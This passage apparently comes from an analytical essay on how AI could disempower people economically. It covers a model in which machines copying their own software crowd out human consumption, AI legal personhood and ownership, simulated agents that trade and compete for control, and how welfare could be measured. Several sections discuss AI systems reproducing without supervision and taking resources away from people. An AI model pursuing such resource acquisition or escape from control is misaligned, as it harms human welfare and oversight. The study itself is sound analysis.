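People could also lose everything without giving up ownership of anything. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how in a mathematical model with three goods: machines, electricity and consumption goods. The supply of electricity is fixed. Each machine lasts one period, during which it can make new machines, consumption goods or both.

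Each machine's software contains a number h. The machine first makes h new machines, then uses its remaining capacity to make consumption goods. It installs its own software on every new machine, so the new machines behave the same way. People do best when h is 1, because each machine then replaces itself and produces as much as possible for them.

The result is easier to see with numbers. Suppose there are 100 units of electricity and a machine that receives e units produces

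output = 4e ÷ (1 + e)

This formula is an illustration, not one that Ely and Szentes use. The economy can then settle in either of two ways.

| | Machines that replace themselves once (h = 1) | Machines that make only machines |
|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | 100 | 300 |
| Electricity per machine | 1 | ⅓ |
| Total output | 200 | 300 |
| Output used to replace machines | 100 | 300 |
| Consumption goods for people | 100 | 0 |

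Suppose a copying error produces a machine with h = 1.1 in the first economy. It makes 1.1 new machines and only 0.9 consumption goods. After 50 generations, it would have about 117 descendants for every one that an ordinary machine has. If its descendants keep spreading, they use electricity that used to produce things for people.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market stops faulty machines from taking over. Nobody pays for a machine with h above 1, so a firm that owns one can't profit from its extra copies and gives it less electricity, and the faulty machines die out. If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity, and the faulty ones take over.

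Ely and Szentes focus mainly on the case between these two, where buyers see a slightly inaccurate signal of how many machines each one made. In the model, even an almost perfect signal fails completely. As a machine's fault gets smaller, its advantage in copying itself shrinks, but the penalty that buyers can impose through prices shrinks much faster. Roughly, if the fault is a tenth as large, the advantage is a tenth as large and the penalty a hundredth. So there is always some fault small enough to spread. The only stable outcome is the right-hand column of the table, with no consumption goods.

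People own all the firms and all the electricity throughout, and their property rights remain intact. But in the final state, the price of electricity and machines is zero because neither can be used to get anything people want, so the property people own is worthless.

### Which assumption does the work

In the model, imperfect transparency determines whether the outcome is good or bad, but only because machines install their own software on the machines they make and nobody can correct it. If a manufacturer installed a verified master copy on every new machine, errors couldn't build up from one generation to the next. Software companies already check, with little effort, that digital copies are exact. It would be much harder to check an AI system that designs or trains its successor, which Ely and Szentes give as a present-day example of machines reproducing.

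The fixed supply of electricity also matters, because extra machines must take power from production for people. However, the model favors people by assuming that they always decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can unplug any machine they distrust.

The model shows where the economy ends up but not how long it takes to get there. A machine that makes 1% more copies than its neighbours needs about 70 generations to double its numbers relative to theirs. If each generation lasted a year, people would have decades to notice that consumption was falling, and a government could ration electricity or order firms to go back to old designs. Larger faults would spread faster but also be easier to detect.

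Marginal Revolution's 2023 blog post about an earlier draft, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests other changes to the model that might weaken the result. The model assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling machines and electricity doubles output. If costs rose as the machines multiplied, it would be harder for them to keep reproducing. The post also suggests contracts between people and machines that go beyond destroying a faulty machine once it is detected. Another suggested change is to have faulty machines gain at the expense of other machines instead of people.

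A broader objection is that selection may not favour selfish AI in the first place. *The Selfish Machine* points out that people deliberately choose which AI systems to copy, and may choose docile and obedient ones, as animal breeders do. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, likewise argues that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. This is a good answer to the claim that evolution makes AI dangerous whatever people do, but a weaker one to Ely and Szentes, whose buyers try to select good machines but fail because they can't see small differences. Still, people in their model, unlike breeders, can't return to the original stock when they notice a bad trait. *The Selfish Machine* also accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

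### What it would mean for AI systems to own and consume

In Ely and Szentes's model, machines take resources without owning them. AI systems can't legally own property today either, since a person or company owns whatever they use. This could change for reasons that have little to do with the interests of AI systems, such as the need to make someone answer for the harm AI agents do. One option Hadfield and Koh discuss is to register a human or company as liable for each agent. But courts are reluctant to hold people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or prevent, and the owner of an agent with very general instructions may not be able to do either.

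The other way is to make the agent a legal person, as the law does with companies. People could then sue it, but winning would be pointless unless the agent owned assets that a court could seize. A reform meant to protect people from AI agents would therefore give those agents property they could spend. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations of this general kind, called A-corps, which AI systems would run.

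*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes where this could lead, in an imagined scenario rather than a forecast. Robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. Each early step sounds harmless, but robots become the world's main producers and consumers, and people become a minority of both consumers and voters.

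We have a little evidence on how AI agents behave when they hold resources. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put groups of six agents, based on GPT or DeepSeek models, in small simulated worlds for 25 days. Each agent used "energy" to run and earned more by solving computer-security tasks, only three of which were available each day. Nobody told the agents to trade, but across 12 of these worlds they made 86 transfers, including loans, and often kept a struggling agent running.

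When Zhang and Shang removed the consequences of running out of energy in four worlds, there was only one transfer, compared with 41 in comparable worlds. The agents still competed for control over who got the tasks, and traded votes for access. This shows that current models can organise an economy among themselves when the rules allow it, but not that they want property, because they learned from human writing, in which many people want it.

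Economists would need to decide when an AI system's spending counts as consumption. If a company's AI buys electricity to process insurance claims, the electricity is a cost of serving customers. But if an AI system that answered to nobody bought electricity to pursue its own goal, the purchase would be much more like a person buying a concert ticket. That wouldn't settle whether the purchase made the AI system better off, and either way it would add nothing to human welfare.

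National accounts have no category for such a consumer, because they count consumption only by households, governments and some non-profit bodies. They treat whatever a company buys as either an input used up in production or an investment. Suppose an AI-run company sells services worth $100 million to households. It spends $50 million on a new data centre and $40 million on electricity, of which $30 million goes on calculations that serve no person. All its suppliers are domestic.

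| | AI system counted as company equipment | AI system counted as a consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | $100 million | $100 million |
| AI consumption | $0 | $30 million |
| Investment | $50 million | $50 million |
| **GDP** | **$150 million** | **$180 million** |

A decision about classification raises GDP by a fifth. The treatment of the data centre is more troubling, because the centre adds $50 million to GDP in both columns whether it will design medicines or only run more calculations for the AI system.

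Net domestic product, which subtracts the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, solves part of this problem. In the numerical version of Ely and Szentes's model, total output at the original prices rises from 200 to 300, while output after replacing the machines falls from 100 to zero. But if AI systems kept adding machines instead of just replacing them, net domestic product would rise too. The safest figure for human welfare is therefore household consumption, reported separately from everything that AI systems buy or build.

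### What makes a claim secure

The example household receives $18,000 a year from dividends and transfers. Its purchasing power this year doesn't measure how secure that income is. If we discount future money at 5% a year, the income is worth $360,000 today if it is certain to continue forever. If there is also a 5% chance each year that it stops for good, it is worth $171,000, and the household has only a 36% chance of still receiving it after 20 years.

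Most property is an entry in a register that a government enforces, ultimately by sending police. Governments have often refused to enforce these entries. Communist and colonial governments seized land from people whose title had seemed secure, even though their economies still needed human work.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments respect people's claims partly because they need productive citizens to pay taxes, soldiers and police to provide security, and officials to carry out the law. Soldiers and police may refuse an order to fire on their neighbours, and officials can bend the law. AI systems could supply the revenue, the security and the administration instead. Elections might continue, but governments would have less to fear from ignoring the results.

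Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar argument about rich elites. He suggests that industrial countries built welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolutions. If elites no longer needed other people as workers or soldiers, they would lose this reason to pay for public education or a universal income. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and says AI might also create great abundance and freedom.

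Redistribution makes up for some of the example household's lost wages. But as Kulveit and colleagues point out, a government that pays people's income gains power over them while they lose power over it. People also can't move to another country as easily as they can change employers.

Governments might also have reasons to keep honouring small claims. Large owners and AI-run companies need courts to enforce their contracts too, and a government that seized pensioners' shares would frighten other investors. It would also gain little, since these claims might be a tiny part of a very rich economy. These reasons are weaker if a government can confiscate one group's property while reliably protecting another's, as many have done.

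### Whether savings will matter

Owning capital might matter more than ever if people lose their other sources of power. Today, exceptional work is hard to buy because talented people are rare and hard to identify, and many care more about their own projects than about pay. A talented AI system could be copied for anyone who could afford the computing. Money would then buy results much more directly, and people without it could no longer make up for it with skill or effort. Those who were rich when AI replaced human work might stay ahead permanently.

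The opposite view is that savings would be nearly worthless. If AI made everyone rich, a little extra money would hardly improve anyone's life. If AI led to a catastrophe, a dictatorship or a command economy, savings might not be honoured at all.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mostly about who would have power and the second about whether an ordinary person should save. Capital could determine who runs the world even if an extra $10,000 made no difference to most people.

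Saving is the better choice for the example household unless it is very confident of one of the extreme outcomes. Suppose it saves $6,000 of its original $60,000 income, and its satisfaction follows the logarithmic utility used earlier to compare incomes. Saving this amount lowers its satisfaction by 0.105 units. If the savings grow tenfold by the time AI has taken over most work, the household can spend an extra $60,000 in one year. That spending adds 1.25 units if the household's income is then $24,000, but only 0.03 if its income is $2 million. The savings add nothing if nobody honours the claim.

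Saving is then worthwhile if the household thinks the chance of the $24,000 outcome is above about 8%. If the savings only keep their value, the chance must be above 47%. Both figures ignore price changes, and spreading the money over several years would make saving more attractive.

The kind of assets the household owns may matter as much as how much it saves. Its bank deposits depend on the central bank as well as the law, and they could lose value even if the bank stayed open. A power station that supplies AI systems might become very valuable, but also more tempting to seize.

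People have lost power before when their assets became less important. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge that gives the example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Carvalho mentions the samurai, who lost their place in Japanese society once conscripted peasants had modern rifles. Many English aristocrats stayed rich for generations, though, so they are a better example of relative than absolute disempowerment.

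### Evidence from resource-rich states

The nearest thing to a real test comes from rentier states, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use them to illustrate how a government can become independent of its people. Citizens who pay no tax have less reason to get involved in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

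*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI tokens, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, and that a core reason is that their governments have no incentive to look after them. The poverty claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has paid for public jobs, health care and subsidies, and average incomes are far above Venezuela's. The Gulf monarchies are better evidence for the narrower claim that citizens can live comfortably on resource income while having little say in how their country is run, a condition fairly close to relative disempowerment.

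Other exceptions are more encouraging. Norway was an established democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has saved much of the revenue in a public fund. Botswana has held regular multiparty elections since independence in 1966, although diamonds have provided much of the government's income. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund created with oil revenue, but the governor vetoed about half the money for the 2016 dividend, so democracy doesn't guarantee the size of the payment.

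These cases suggest that strong institutions help if they exist before the money arrives, but there are few cases and the countries differ in many other ways. Norway is also a poor test of a government that doesn't need its people, since Norwegians still work, pay high taxes and staff the army. The same is partly true of every oil state. Gulf rulers, for example, need soldiers, officials and millions of foreign workers. A government with capable AI systems might need none of them, so evidence from oil states could lead us to underestimate the danger.

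Foreign workers do much of the work in the Gulf but have few political rights there, so being economically necessary doesn't guarantee power. People who stop being necessary don't necessarily lose everything either, since rich countries support many retired and disabled people who will never work again. But those people have working relatives who vote, and under full automation nobody would have working relatives.

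### Owners, aligned AI and the vote

People who doubt that humans will lose control often point out that AI systems have human owners. When a pension fund's manager buys shares, we still count the pensioners as the investors, and we could treat an AI manager the same way. If human owners effectively controlled half of the $192 of AI-directed spending in year 20, people would direct 74% of the economy instead of the 47% calculated earlier.

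*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that owners would keep effective control. Investors might find that they earn the most by pooling their capital and letting a few human or AI agents run it with as much freedom as possible. Each owner would then have a valuable claim but almost no influence over how the money was used.

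A practical test is whether owners can take money out of their companies. A shareholder who can sell her shares and buy a house still directs part of the economy, even if she never attends a meeting. If the AI managers always reinvest the profits and nobody can remove them, her ownership is mostly formal. If owners can take money out, that addresses the worry about AI control, but the owners may still be a small group.

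Kulveit and colleagues argue that the problem could remain even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, because each system could follow its instructions while the whole economy moved in a direction that nobody chose. For example, ten companies might all prefer to keep people in charge of their investments. If doing so cost each of them 5% of its revenue, the first to stop could undercut the rest, and obedient AI systems would help it do so.

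Aligned AI would help more than this example suggests. An adviser that understood its owner's interests would warn that owner about the trend, and could help the owners negotiate a rule binding all ten companies. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that can represent people faithfully at the speed of an automated economy. The problem would remain where the owners' interests really conflicted, as those of rival governments often do.

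The law could also keep people in control. *How to Count AIs* argues that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute income to those who lose their jobs. This is true at first, and it is a strong reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable. But it assumes that governments will keep obeying voters, which Kulveit and Carvalho doubt.

The disagreement matters for timing because, if votes lose force as governments come to depend less on people, rules will be easier to secure early than late. *Position* makes this argument for its tax on tokens. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue progressively and restricting what AI systems may own. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would have a growing incentive to evade them and countries that adopted them could fall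 behind those that didn't.

Finally, the process might stop early. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. An energy shortage, a war or public opposition could interrupt it. In the earlier example, if growth in AI-directed spending slowed to 3% after ten years, the human share would stay at 80%. But an interruption might come too late, since the human share falls fastest in the second and third decades.

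### Indicators to watch

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much these systems spend without supervision. In government, they suggest tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces. They also suggest using the complexity of legislation to judge whether people can still understand the law, but this is a weak indicator because tax codes were too complex for most people to understand long before AI.

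Some of their measures appear in the table below, along with others that follow from the arguments above.

| What to measure | Warning sign | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption per person after inflation, including the median | It falls while GDP grows | People may be saving more |
| Household consumption as a share of GDP | It falls for many years | It is about 40% in China, mainly because of high saving and investment |
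| AI spending that no person approves | It grows much faster than household spending | A person may approve purchases without reading them |
| Profits that AI companies pay out to human owners | They stay low after the companies mature | Owners may be able to sell their shares instead |
| Assets under AI control with no human beneficiary | They become a noticeable share of wealth | Trusts and shell companies can hide them |
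| Government revenue from people's work and spending | It falls towards zero | A well-run public fund would have the same effect |
| Court rulings in favour of ordinary people against governments and large companies | Losers stop complying with them | People may stop suing if they expect to lose |

No single indicator is enough. A fall in household consumption per person would be evidence of absolute disempowerment, but relative disempowerment would show up first in the figures on AI spending and ownership. The last two rows concern how secure human claims are, which could weaken while consumption was still rising.

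Wages and share prices would be poor measures of whether human claims still direct the economy. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines can do everything, so high wages would not rule out a later collapse. Share prices could keep rising even if most companies in the index sold mainly to each other's machines. Statistical offices would also need to start collecting data on AI spending while it is still small, because they need a baseline to identify a trend.

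## Adding what money does not buy

A household with a secure income can still lose things it never paid for. The example household does 400 hours of paid work a year instead of 2,000. Its budget shows the lost wages, but not what else its members got from their jobs or what they do with the 1,600 hours they no longer work. Economic measures would differ on whether those hours are a large gain or a large loss.

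### How closely income follows welfare today

In *Beyond GDP?* (2015), the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow imagine someone who will live as a randomly chosen resident of a country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, overworked or idle, or whether they will reach old age. Jones and Klenow calculate what share of American consumption would make life in the United States as attractive to this person as life in the other country. For France that share is 92%, although French income per person was 67% of the American level.

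In the simplest version of their measure,

lifetime welfare = e × (ū + log c + v − ½σ²)

Welfare is life expectancy (e) multiplied by the value of a typical year. That value rises with average consumption (c) and leisure (v), and falls with inequality in consumption (σ², the variance of log consumption). The constant ū represents the value of simply being alive. Jones and Klenow set it so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million.

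Across 13 countries with detailed household surveys, the correlation between income and welfare is 0.98. With cruder data for 152 countries, it is 0.96. The two measures can still differ widely for individual countries, and the median gap among the 13 is about 35%. The table shows how each adjustment changes the scores of three of the countries with the largest gaps.

| | France | Russia | South Africa (1993) |
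|---|---|---|---|
| **Income per person (US = 100)** | **67** | **37** | **16** |
| Life expectancy | +17% | −39% | −43% |
| Share of income consumed | −14% | −22% | +2% |
| Leisure | +9% | +4% | +6% |
| Inequality of consumption and working hours | +25% | +14% | −25% |
| **Welfare (US = 100)** | **92** | **21** | **7** |

The correlation is so high partly because incomes in the richest of the 13 countries are more than 64 times those in the poorest. Halving a poor country's score barely changes its position on that scale. Consumption is also part of the welfare measure, so the two would tend to rise together whatever else happened in people's lives.

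### Why the correlation may not carry over

Nearly everyone in these countries lived on income from work, either their own or somebody else's. Where incomes were high, people usually also had the other benefits of a job, and governments had reason to keep workers healthy and educated. Comparing countries therefore can't separate the effects of income from the effects of these other benefits. If people received income without anyone working for it, they might not get some of those benefits.

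The measure couldn't detect their loss either, because it treats work only as a cost. In Jones and Klenow's main version, the cost rises with the square of the hours worked:

cost of work = 7.1 × (hours per year ÷ 5,840)²

The 5,840 hours are 16 hours a day for a year. If two adults in the example household share the paid work equally, each goes from 1,000 hours to 200. The formula counts this as equal to a 22% increase in consumption, whether they wanted to work less or couldn't find more work. South Africa similarly gets a 6% bonus for leisure, although many South Africans worked few hours because they couldn't find a job.

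In their *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"* (2016), Jones and Klenow also acknowledge that the index works poorly during periods of transition, because it assumes that leisure and mortality at each age stay fixed. Rapid automation would bring such a transition.

### What a job supplies besides pay

In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had much more time to read, yet loans from the local library fell by about half. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a structure for the day, regular contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose and a position in society, and that unemployed people struggle to find these elsewhere.

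A job also gives workers bargaining power, both with employers who need them and with governments that rely on their taxes.

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), by Hussam, Kelley, Lane and Zahra, separates the effect of having a job from the effect of its pay more cleanly than most research. In an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, one group received paid work, a second received the same amount of money without working, and a third received neither. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than the money alone did, and 66% of those with work were willing to continue temporarily without pay. But refugees in a camp have few other ways to fill a day, so the same job might improve well-being less for someone with hobbies and family nearby.

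Studies of unemployment in rich countries have found similar results. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, followed the same German men over several years and found that losing a job reduced life satisfaction much more than the lost income could explain. In *Well-Being over Time in Britain and the USA* (2004), Blanchflower and Oswald estimated that an unemployed American man would need about $60,000 a year, on top of his lost pay, to be as happy as if he had a job. The sum is large partly because extra income had only a small effect on reported happiness in their data.

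All these unemployed people lived among others who had jobs, and some of their unhappiness came from the comparison. In British data, Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) found that unemployed people, especially men, were less unhappy when their partner or more people in their region were also out of work. If machines did everyone's job, people without jobs would have no employed people to compare themselves with.

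Evidence from retirement supports this interpretation. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that unemployed Germans became substantially more satisfied with life when they officially retired, although their days hardly changed. They were no longer breaking the social rule that people of working age should work. But most retired people have worked for decades and expected to stop at about the same age as their friends. A 25-year-old whom no employer had ever needed would have neither advantage.

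Lottery winners show what happens when people get money and keep the option to work. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes stayed more satisfied with life than comparable players, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. An earlier Swedish study found that winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1.1% of the prize, or $1,100 for every $100,000. Most of them kept working, so we can learn little from their satisfaction about people who have money but can't find a job.

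### Guaranteed-income trials

Trials of guaranteed income come closer to the example household's situation, because the money arrives every month.

| Trial | Payment | Effect on work | Effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–2018 | €560 a month for two years to 2,000 unemployed people | Slightly more days in work in the second year | Life satisfaction of 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group |
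| Texas and Illinois, 2020–2023 | $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people on low incomes | One to two hours less a week | Less stress and better mental health in the first year, but the improvement then faded |
| Germany, 2021–2024 | €1,200 a month for three years to just over 100 people living alone | No clear change | Higher life satisfaction |

The Finnish result is the weakest of the three because fewer than a third of recipients answered the survey, and an even smaller share of the comparison group did.

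The trials are good evidence that unconditional income doesn't make people miserable or idle. But they tested adding money to a society where people still worked. Recipients could keep their jobs, and everyone knew when the payments would end. A few thousand recipients also couldn't drive up rents the way a whole country might. Full automation would take away people's chance to be useful to an employer, and none of the trials did that.

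### The case for free time

Many people would be glad to lose their jobs if they could keep the pay. Work can be dangerous, boring or humiliating, and it takes time away from children and friends. Averaged over the whole population, including children and pensioners, the French worked 535 hours a year per person, compared with 877 in the United States. Jones and Klenow count the shorter hours as one of France's advantages.

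For *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), Knabe, Rätzel, Schöb and Weimann asked employed and unemployed Germans how they had felt during each activity of the previous day. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and felt worse than the employed did during the same activities. But while the employed were at work, the unemployed were doing things that were more enjoyable than working, and over the whole day the two groups felt about equally good.

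Unemployment did these people little harm if welfare means experienced well-being, but it did them considerable harm if welfare means getting what they want, because they wanted a life with a job.

If nobody needed to work, the benefits of a job would not all be lost to the same extent. Status depends largely on comparison, so unemployment might be much less shameful if everyone were unemployed, though people could find other ways to rank each other. Clubs, classes and volunteering could provide structure and company if people organised and attended them. The villagers of Marienthal had time for such activities but were also poor, so their experience is a bad guide to life in an affluent society.

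Bargaining power is much harder to replace. Studies of individuals also can't measure its loss, because an unemployed person today still benefits from the votes, taxes and strikes of people who work. Free time could therefore improve people's daily lives while leaving them less able to protect the income they live on.

### Adjusting income by people's own preferences

Marc Fleurbaey's version of equivalent income gives a dollar value to health and other things that have no price. *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach* (2008) adjusts people's income up or down by the amount they would pay for these things. Someone with an income of $40,000 who would give up $10,000 a year to be in perfect health has an equivalent income of $30,000.

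Researchers have already included work in measures of welfare. *Does going beyond income make a difference?* combined income with health, unemployment, housing quality, crime and the environment for people across the European Union. Decancq and Schokkaert (2014) also list employment and social interactions among what an income measure leaves out.

The data can come from asking people what they would pay, or from a statistical analysis of life satisfaction. In a simple version of the second method,

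satisfaction = a × log(income) − b × (1 if unemployed, otherwise 0)

An unemployed person's equivalent income is then their income multiplied by e^(−b/a). Suppose b is 0.6 and a is 1, both invented values. The example household's equivalent income at the old prices is $33,200 if half of its housing and energy is a necessity. Multiplying by this factor would reduce it to $18,200. If a is 0.5, so that income matters half as much, the result is $10,000. Jones and Klenow's leisure formula would instead raise the $33,200 to about $40,500.

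So the household's loss of work could multiply its score by 0.3 to 1.2, depending on whether the evaluator treats its members as unemployed or at leisure. People's own preferences should settle this, but any estimate of b made today includes the shame of being unemployed while others work. Using that estimate for a society without jobs would lower the score for shame that people might no longer feel. The evaluator would have to ask people again after the change whether they would pay to have a job, to have something useful to do, or only to see more people.

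The reference point can also change the result. If the reference is a good job, the measure subtracts from the incomes of people without one, whereas if it is a life of leisure, the measure subtracts from the incomes of people who have to work. The evaluator should use the same reference at both dates and report whether a different one would reverse the conclusion.

### Capabilities and autonomy

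The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that we should judge welfare by what people are able to do and be. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting could choose to eat more. By this standard, it matters whether members of the example household could do more paid work, even if they wouldn't choose to.

They have lost that option, but they now have time to study, raise children or look after a parent, provided that they can afford to live somewhere suitable. Autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life, could also rise or fall. It rises if people no longer have to obey a manager to pay the rent, but falls if the household depends on a payment that an official can stop or on an AI assistant that steers its decisions.

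Capabilities are hard to measure because surveys mostly record what people do rather than what they could have done. Researchers would need to ask what people tried to do and what stopped them, and preferably test the answers, for example by checking whether a person who appeals an AI system's decision can get a human to review it. Somebody also has to decide which capabilities to include and how to weight them.

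Researchers often count how many basic items each person lacks. Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025) propose a small group of such measures, for acute poverty, moderate poverty and well-being. A standard index multiplies the share of people who are poor in several respects by the average share of the listed items they lack. If 20% of people are poor and lack half of the items on average, the index is 0.10. This works well for clean water and schooling, but a person could have everything on the list and still have no influence over their life.

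### Reported life satisfaction

The simplest method is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. This requires no prices or list of capabilities, and people decide for themselves how much importance to give work. Benjamin (2015), in *How should we measure wellbeing?*, objects that a single question about happiness or life satisfaction misses some things people care about. For example, someone might rate a comfortable life at 8 and still prefer a harder life with more purpose.

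Sen's main objection was that people adapt to poor conditions. People who have long been poor or powerless may learn to want little and report that they are content. A generation that grew up without any say in the economy might therefore report being as content as its grandparents did, even if many of the grandparents would have hated to live that way.

People adapt to some conditions much better than to others. In a 15-year German study, Lucas, Clark, Georgellis and Diener (2004) found that many people's satisfaction hadn't fully recovered years after they had been unemployed, even once they had found another job. So if satisfaction scores stayed stable after jobs disappeared, that would be reassuring about daily life, but it wouldn't show that people had lost nothing.

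Fleurbaey prefers equivalent income partly because it doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale. A patient who has adapted to an illness may report 8 out of 10 and still be willing to pay a great deal for a cure. Equivalent income solves only part of the problem, because people can also stop wanting what they have gone without. Someone who has never had a vote, for example, might not be willing to pay anything for one.

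| | Adjusted income | Capabilities | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | What people would pay for health, work or company | People's real options, including those they don't use | Regular surveys of the same people |
| Lost work | A gain or a loss, depending on preferences and the reference point | Fewer options to work, more options for using time | Whatever change people report |
| Main weakness | Answers are hypothetical and depend on today's norms | Options are hard to observe, and someone has to choose the list | People adapt, and use the scale differently |

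The three methods fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use them together. If adjusted income and life satisfaction both rose while people's options narrowed, the obvious thing to suspect would be that people had got used to having fewer options. If people had more options but felt worse, they might need help using their time. An evaluator who could run only one survey should probably ask about life satisfaction and add a few questions on health, loneliness, and whether people could change jobs, move home or get an unwelcome decision changed if they tried.

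### Ruan's theory of flourishing

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) proposes a broader standard for economies in which AI can do much of the cognitive work. Under this standard, the value of an AI system, or of the institutions around it, is how much it adds to people's lasting ability to flourish compared with what would have happened without it. Flourishing includes physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being.

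Gains in one area can't always make up for losses in another. Ruan proposes minimum levels for health and material security, control over one's own decisions, the treatment of minorities, and the environment. A project that pushed people below one of these levels would fail no matter how much it benefited everyone else.

Ruan argues for comparing whole ways of life with and without the jobs, including whatever replaces the routine, esteem and company those jobs provided. This comparison is a useful correction to a measure like Jones and Klenow's. Ruan wants every large programme that replaces workers to report its effects on income, health, relationships, skills and use of time.

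But we can't yet use the theory to tell whether the example household is better off. It has no equations, and Ruan leaves calibration for later. Ruan also doesn't specify the minimum levels, although the answer would depend on them in many cases. If they were high, many of today's jobs would fall below them too. It also isn't clear how to judge a change that lifts 100 people above a minimum and pushes one below it.

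Ruan's worked example doesn't involve a difficult choice. Two firms use identical AI systems to halve the human hours needed per unit of output. One dismisses workers quickly and monitors the rest, while the other offers wage insurance, shorter hours and a share of the profits. The second firm is better for workers in every respect on Ruan's list, so it would rank higher under almost any theory that counts workers. A harder test would compare a firm that paid former staff generously but gave them nothing to do with one that kept them in dull jobs on lower pay.

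Some of the theory would be very hard to measure. Ruan counts a "collective expansion of consciousness" as a form of value. This means a greater shared capacity for reflection, moral concern and coordinated action, and Ruan accepts that no single score could represent it. For now, the theory is best used as a checklist. Ruan also allows for a partial ranking, in which one option counts as better only if it ranks higher under all plausible weights.

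### Official measures beyond GDP

Governments are discussing a simpler list. The United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), by an independent expert group, proposes 31 indicators to accompany GDP, including disposable income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness, and time spent on unpaid housework and care. Close to half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, for which many countries already collect data.

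The group warns that judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone would be "myopic". But several of its indicators are based on the assumption that people work. One is the rate of labour underutilisation, which counts people who want work, or more of it, and can't get it. The rate would be high if automation left people without jobs they wanted, but close to zero if people stopped wanting jobs, whether for good or bad reasons.

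The list also includes the share of young people who are not in employment, education or training, as an indicator of human capital. If there were no jobs, this share would include almost every young person who had finished studying. The indicator would then show a serious decline, and Jones and Klenow's index would show a gain, regardless of whether these people were thriving or in despair. Measures of loneliness and life satisfaction would remain more meaningful. None of the 31 indicators directly measures people's bargaining power or their influence over the government.

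The experts couldn't agree on a single headline number. One option they considered is household income adjusted for inequality. Another starts from that figure and reduces it when a country does badly on health, the environment or other parts of life. Research offers reasonable weights for life expectancy, but the experts say weights based on people's preferences don't yet exist for some of the other parts.

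Fleurbaey argues in *On dashboards and indicators* (2026) that a list of indicators and a summary number should be used together, and that the summary should determine what goes on the list. The expert group he advised chose its list first and recommended that any headline number reflect that list as closely as possible. Fleurbaey's order makes more sense for an automated economy, because nobody can say whether a fall in employment is good news without first deciding whether work is good in itself.

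A rival proposal from the World Economic Forum (2026) would combine an improved version of GDP with an index of typical households' living standards. This would show when output rose but most households gained nothing, although a single total could still hide that if output grew quickly enough.

On 10 November 2026, the United Nations (2026) announced that talks between governments were resuming and would lead towards negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Governments and others who had commented were still divided over whether to have one headline number, a few, or none. Some countries have gone ahead on their own. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data, and the UK tracks 59 indicators of well-being.

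Timing may be a bigger problem than the choice of indicators. Several indicators appear two to four years late. If many people lost their jobs within a few years, a government might not learn how lonely they had become until after it had set the rules for their new income.

### If AI systems have welfare

All these measures count only people. We don't know whether any AI system has experiences or interests that could make its existence go well or badly. Perrier and Ruan both leave this question open and treat it as separate from how capable a system is. An AI agent that negotiates brilliantly could have no welfare, even though a much simpler system might have some.

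Even if AI systems had welfare, that would not change whether the example household was better off, but it could change whether the economy as a whole had improved, because that depends on whose welfare counts.

The price of AI services would then leave out effects on the AI systems, just as the price of a product can leave out the harm its factory does by polluting a river. The example household pays $3,000 for services that used to cost $30,000. The $27,000 saving would overstate the gain to everyone affected if providing the services harmed the AI systems, and understate it if the systems benefited from the work.

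Depending on the numbers, the possible welfare of AI systems could be an overwhelming consideration or an irrelevant one. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI system serve one household, and there is a 1% chance that such copies have welfare. If they do, each loses a tenth as much as the household gains. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1, which equals the household's gain. But because the copies are alike, either all of them have welfare or none do, so there is a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of a loss 100 times as large as the gain. The result also depends on whether 1,000 copies count as 1,000 individuals, which nobody knows how to decide.

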